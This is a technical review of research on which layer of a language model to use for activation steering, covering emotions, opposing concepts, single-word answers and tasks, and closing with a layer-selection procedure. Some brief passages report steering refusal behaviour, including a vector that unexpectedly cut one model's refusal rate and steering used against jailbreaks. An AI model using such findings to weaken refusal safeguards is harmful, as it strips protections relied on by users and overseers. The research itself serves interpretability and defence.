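For example, suppose L is 30, θ is 0.5 and τ is 0. If probe accuracy is 0.60 at layer 10, 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 29, the products are 0.1 × 20 = 2, 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. Steering should then work best at layer 20, although the probe is most accurate at layer 29.

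### Steering emotions in three models

Developers often choose a steering layer by probe accuracy, and Wang and colleagues tested whether this works. For each emotion and layer, they computed a difference-of-means vector from examples of the emotion and neutral examples, removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, and scaled it to 12% of the activation's length. They added this vector while the model generated text, then used a separate classifier to estimate how likely the text was to express the emotion.

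In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27, probes did best at layer 27. The joy vector had almost no effect there:

| Where the joy vector enters | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

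The 26-fold difference between the first and last rows, which Wang and colleagues emphasize, compares four injections with one. Dividing the four-layer effect by four gives 0.137 per injection, about the same as the effect for layer 18 alone. The effects for the two single layers differ about sevenfold, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

Their sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence, with 100 generated texts per layer for each emotion and steering strength. Steering had near-zero effect in the first six layers and the last three. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Most of the evidence concerns joy. When GPT-5.5 rated the effects of four-layer steering on 150 prompts, joy rose by 0.246, but sadness and anger rose by only about 0.02.

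Across the three models, steering worked best at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74, while probes worked best at depths ranging from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best range for steering is stable across architectures. But one model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, hardly responded to steering. Injecting the joy vector at four layers raised the probability of joy by 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the model's best steering layer may just be the highest point of a noisy curve. The probe results also come from an unusual test, in which Wang and colleagues trained probes on audio or images and applied them to text. Probes trained on text might work best at other layers.

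In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy and steering conflict less than the distance between their peaks suggests. Probe accuracy had reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering on average across emotions. Accuracy therefore indicated where steering became possible, but not where it stopped working. At around layer 23, the emotion's name began to appear among the logit lens's top 50 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding a vector after this point is too late to change the model's choice of words.

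To test the two-factor formula, Wang and colleagues searched for the best θ and τ separately for each model. The formula gave the right layer for Qwen2.5-Omni, layer 16 instead of 15 for Phi-4-Multimodal, and layer 10 instead of 19 for MiniCPM-o. The exact match is weak evidence, because they fitted two parameters to a single layer. No choice of θ and τ could have prevented the nine-layer miss, because both factors can only shrink after the layer where decoding works best, so the formula can't place the best layer for steering any later than that. They propose a missing third factor, but MiniCPM-o barely responds to steering, so noise could also have shifted its measured peak.

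### Where the two layers nearly coincide

Scherbakov and colleagues found much smaller gaps with their vectors for pairs of opposites. They steered three models' replies to neutral prompts toward one side of a pair, such as hardiness or helplessness. One prompt asked for a short post on whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. Another language model rated how clearly each reply expressed the intended side, on a scale from 0 to 2.

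| Model | Best-reading depth | Best-steering depth | Layers apart | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 7 | Wang and colleagues |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 10 | |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 9 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 4 | Scherbakov and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1 | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 2 | |

Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies measured reading differently. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same kind of vector for reading and steering, and measured how clearly the projections of single tokens onto it separated the two sides. They steered only in the middle third of each network, so they could not have found that steering works best near the output. Within that range, though, the ratings peaked well away from both ends.

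They then examined why the middle layers work. The residual stream is a running sum, so a difference-of-means vector is one too:

vₗ = Δe + Σ (a_b + m_b)

Δe is the difference between the two sides' token embeddings. For each block b below layer l, a_b and m_b are the differences in the attention and MLP outputs. Projecting each m_b onto the final-layer vector shows whether that MLP strengthens or weakens the concept.

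In all three models, the MLPs shrank the concept's representation through a stretch of layers before the midpoint, then began to strengthen it. The switch came at block 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, block 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and block 23 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, within one block of the layer where steering worked best in each model. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs shrank the representation of the situation shared by both stories in a pair about as much as they shrank the contrast between the stories, so the early shrinking isn't specific to the concept.

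A vector that enters too early therefore shrinks before it reaches the layers that build up the concept, and one that enters too late misses some of those layers. Scherbakov and colleagues express this as a predicted effect for a vector entering at block r:

E(r) = Σ_{b≥r} m_b⁺ × Π_{r≤c<b} (1 + g_c)

In this formula, m_b is the size of the MLP's write along the final vector, and m_b⁺ is the same number with negative values set to zero. g_c is the MLP write at block c divided by everything that attention and the MLPs have written along that vector so far. The product tracks how much the injected vector shrinks or grows before it reaches block b.

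Suppose four blocks have MLP writes of −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the accumulated total stays at 0.5, so g is −0.2 in the first two blocks and 0.2 in the last two. A vector entering at the first block gets 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.77, or about 0.14. Entering at the second block gives 0.18, at the third 0.22 and at the fourth 0.10. The best entry point is the third block, which is the first to build up the concept.

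Unlike the two-factor formula, this formula has no parameters fitted to the steering results, and it needs only activations from the stories used to build the vectors. It predicted the best layer correctly for Qwen3-8B and was one layer off for the other two models, but choosing the middle layer would have been off by only one or two layers in these models. Its predictions also followed the ratings across all the tested layers, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, which is better evidence for the formula.

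The writes were measured on ordinary text, so they don't directly show how an MLP responds to an injected vector. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B by adding small vectors to the MLPs' inputs. At block 10, the MLP wrote back −0.19 for each unit of a concept vector and −0.34 for each unit of a random one. For concept vectors, the response was slightly negative at block 22 and +0.01 at block 26. The later MLPs seem to preserve an injected concept more than they amplify it.

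### Steering toward a single word

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found tasks on which steering works only in late layers, even though too few layers would be expected to remain near the output for it to work. The prompts, such as "2 + 5 =" and "The opposite of hot is", have one-token answers. For each group of tasks, Billa picked one answer, such as "9" or "thin", and built a difference-of-means vector from the prompts with that answer and those without it. Billa then added this vector to the model's activations on the other prompts and measured how much more likely the chosen token became.

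In Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25, steering worked best at layers 22 to 24 and had almost no effect at the middle layer. In another test, adding a vector pointing from prompts about London to prompts about Paris at layer 13 did not change how the model continued "Big Ben is located in", but adding it at layer 22 made the model write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris.

Logit-lens accuracy predicted which layers would work for steering. A layer's accuracy is the share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first at that layer. Accuracy was zero through layer 15 for all five groups of tasks and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows the steering effect at the layer where each lens was most accurate, as a share of the largest effect at any layer.

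| Task | Best-steering layer | Effect at the logit lens's layer | Effect at the tuned lens's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences, such as months | 24 | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes, such as plurals | 23 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 0.1% | 100% |

The logit lens failed on geography because it picked the final layer, where steering had no effect. With that layer excluded, it picks the correct one. The tuned lens can read an answer before the model has converted it to the format the unembedding uses, so it usually picked a layer too early for steering.

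These results make sense because the computation remaining after layer 23 or 24 is short and nearly linear. If the logit lens can already decode "9" at that point, adding a vector toward "9" directly raises the score of "9". The two-factor formula's assumption that later layers must translate the vector into words doesn't hold here, because the vector already points to the word.

Logit-lens accuracy also predicted which concepts a vector could steer. Across 24 two-way distinctions, such as Europe or Asia, the rank correlation between peak accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts with very low accuracy and very small steering effects inflate these correlations. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models. For example, odd versus even numbers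 had a peak accuracy of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, but steering changed the probability of the chosen answer by less than 0.01.

Billa also argues that trained probes are a poor guide to where to steer, since they scored above 93% at every layer. For sequences, steering had an effect of 0.004 at the layer with the best probe, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. But only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, "November". If the probe's task was to pick these out, a classifier that always predicted "no" would have scored 98%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about probes with balanced training data.

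### A word or an instruction

These results may fit together because steering a broad behavior requires middle layers, while steering toward a single word requires late ones. A joyful tone affects many words, and the right ones depend on the context, so later layers have to compute them, whereas "Paris" is the same word in every context.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that this division is incomplete. Nadaf steered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks that mostly have one-word answers, such as giving an antonym, a capital city or a past tense. Nadaf computed each steering vector as the difference in mean activations between prompts with correct worked examples and prompts with none. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, but Nadaf could decode the answers with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32.

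The difference comes from what the vectors encode. Billa's vector for "thin" pushes the model toward the same word on every prompt. Nadaf's antonym vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so it can't contain the answer. It must instead specify an operation that later layers apply. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors, the top tokens were incoherent, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time.

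| What the vector carries | Where steering worked best | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A task, such as giving an antonym | Layers 2–8 of 32 or 42 | Nadaf |
| A tone or attitude, such as joy or helplessness | Relative depth 0.44–0.74 | Wang and colleagues; Scherbakov and colleagues |
| One particular word, such as "Paris" | Layers 22–24 of 26 | Billa |

Refusal is partly a broad behavior, because it shapes the whole reply, and partly a choice of word, because it largely determines how the reply opens. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa found that a refusal vector worked from layer 8 to the last layer, a wider range than for factual answers.

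This explanation rests on comparisons between studies that also differ in their models, steering strengths and ways of building vectors. A direct test would steer the same model on the same prompts with two vectors, one built from worked examples of antonyms and one pointing to the word "cold". If the explanation is right, the antonym vector should work best in early layers and the "cold" vector in late ones.

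### Other differences between layers

The best layer also varies between broad behaviors. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) steered three 7B to 8B models at early, middle and late layers. Steering worked best in the middle to late layers for positive sentiment, and in the middle layers for honest disagreement with a user. For toxicity and refusal, the best layer depended on the model. On three of the four tasks, difference-of-means vectors had the wrong sign at most layers. One vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%.

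Steering also seems to require a larger vector near the output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) added sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal and looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The share of features that never reached this threshold rose from 12% at 77% depth to 27% at 85% depth in Gemma-2-2B, and from 3% at 48% depth to 46% at 86% depth in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, all 300 features reached the threshold at both 47% and 72% depth, and the average coefficient needed rose only from 6.1 to 6.7.

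Part of this loss may occur because activations grow with depth, so a coefficient of 20 is a smaller relative push in a late layer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same range of coefficients was strong enough to make much of the output incoherent at 92% depth in Gemma-2-2B.

A result from a larger model also weakly favors earlier layers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B with features from an autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80. They got better results by adding the features at layer 33, which they suggest leaves more layers to process the change. But they were studying how models recover from off-topic steering, and chose the layer partly because it made recoveries easier to interpret, so the strongest steering may come from a different layer.

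Choosing the layer that best separates the two classes doesn't work reliably. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered five models toward six personality traits and measured the probability of the answer that matched the trait. Across the models, this probability averaged 76.5% with steering at the most separable layer, 76.6% with steering at a random layer, and 75.3% without steering. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the most separable layer was worse than not steering at all. The paper's own method, which favors layers where the differences between paired examples are widely spread, averaged 78.0%.

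Choosing layers by steering the model on labeled prompts averaged 81.3% over budgets of one to three layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. It took 16 minutes instead of 8 to run all six tasks, but the extra time is small for a vector that a developer plans to use repeatedly.

### A procedure for choosing the layer

Formulas and lenses can narrow the search, but a developer still has to test the intervention itself.

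1. Decide whether the vector should carry a task, a tone or a particular word. Start with the first quarter of the network for a task, relative depths of 0.4 to 0.75 for a tone, and the last quarter for a word. For a word, the logit lens can narrow this down, but leave out the final layer. Include a few layers outside the starting range in case the vector behaves differently than expected.

2. Build a separate vector at each candidate layer, because concept directions change with depth. Scale it to a fraction of the typical activation length there, leaving out the first token. In one experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues included that token, which made the scale 10 to 16 times too large. At the two higher strengths, only one of the 20 vectors still produced its concept, by making the model repeat "I".

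3. Try several strengths and both signs at each layer, and compare the results with random vectors of the same length. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B away from harmful content during jailbreak attacks, which lowered a harmfulness score from 0.53 to 0.08. Random vectors lowered it to 0.38, a third of the reduction.

4. Score whole replies, since a change in the first token's probability may not last. In 3.8% of replies, the Llama-3.3-70B that McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered off topic noticeably restarted and gave a better answer. Rate relevance and fluency along with the intended behavior. Scherbakov and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so a reply that expresses the concept perfectly but is incoherent scores zero.

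5. Measure side effects on unrelated text and tasks. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni toward joy barely changed GPT-5.5's fluency ratings, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.6 to 8.4. Its score on a set of math problems went from 16% to 18%, within noise, but a score that starts so low leaves little room to detect damage.

6. Compare layers at the strength where each produces the desired effect, and pick the one with the fewest side effects. At a fixed strength, a layer can look safe only because the vector does nothing there.

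7. Add a second layer only if it beats a stronger vector at one layer. In Llama-3B, the average for TopoSteer rose from 72.8% with one layer to 81.4% with two, then fell to 80.5% with three.

8. As with a monitor, confirm the final choice on held-out prompts and repeat the test after any model update.
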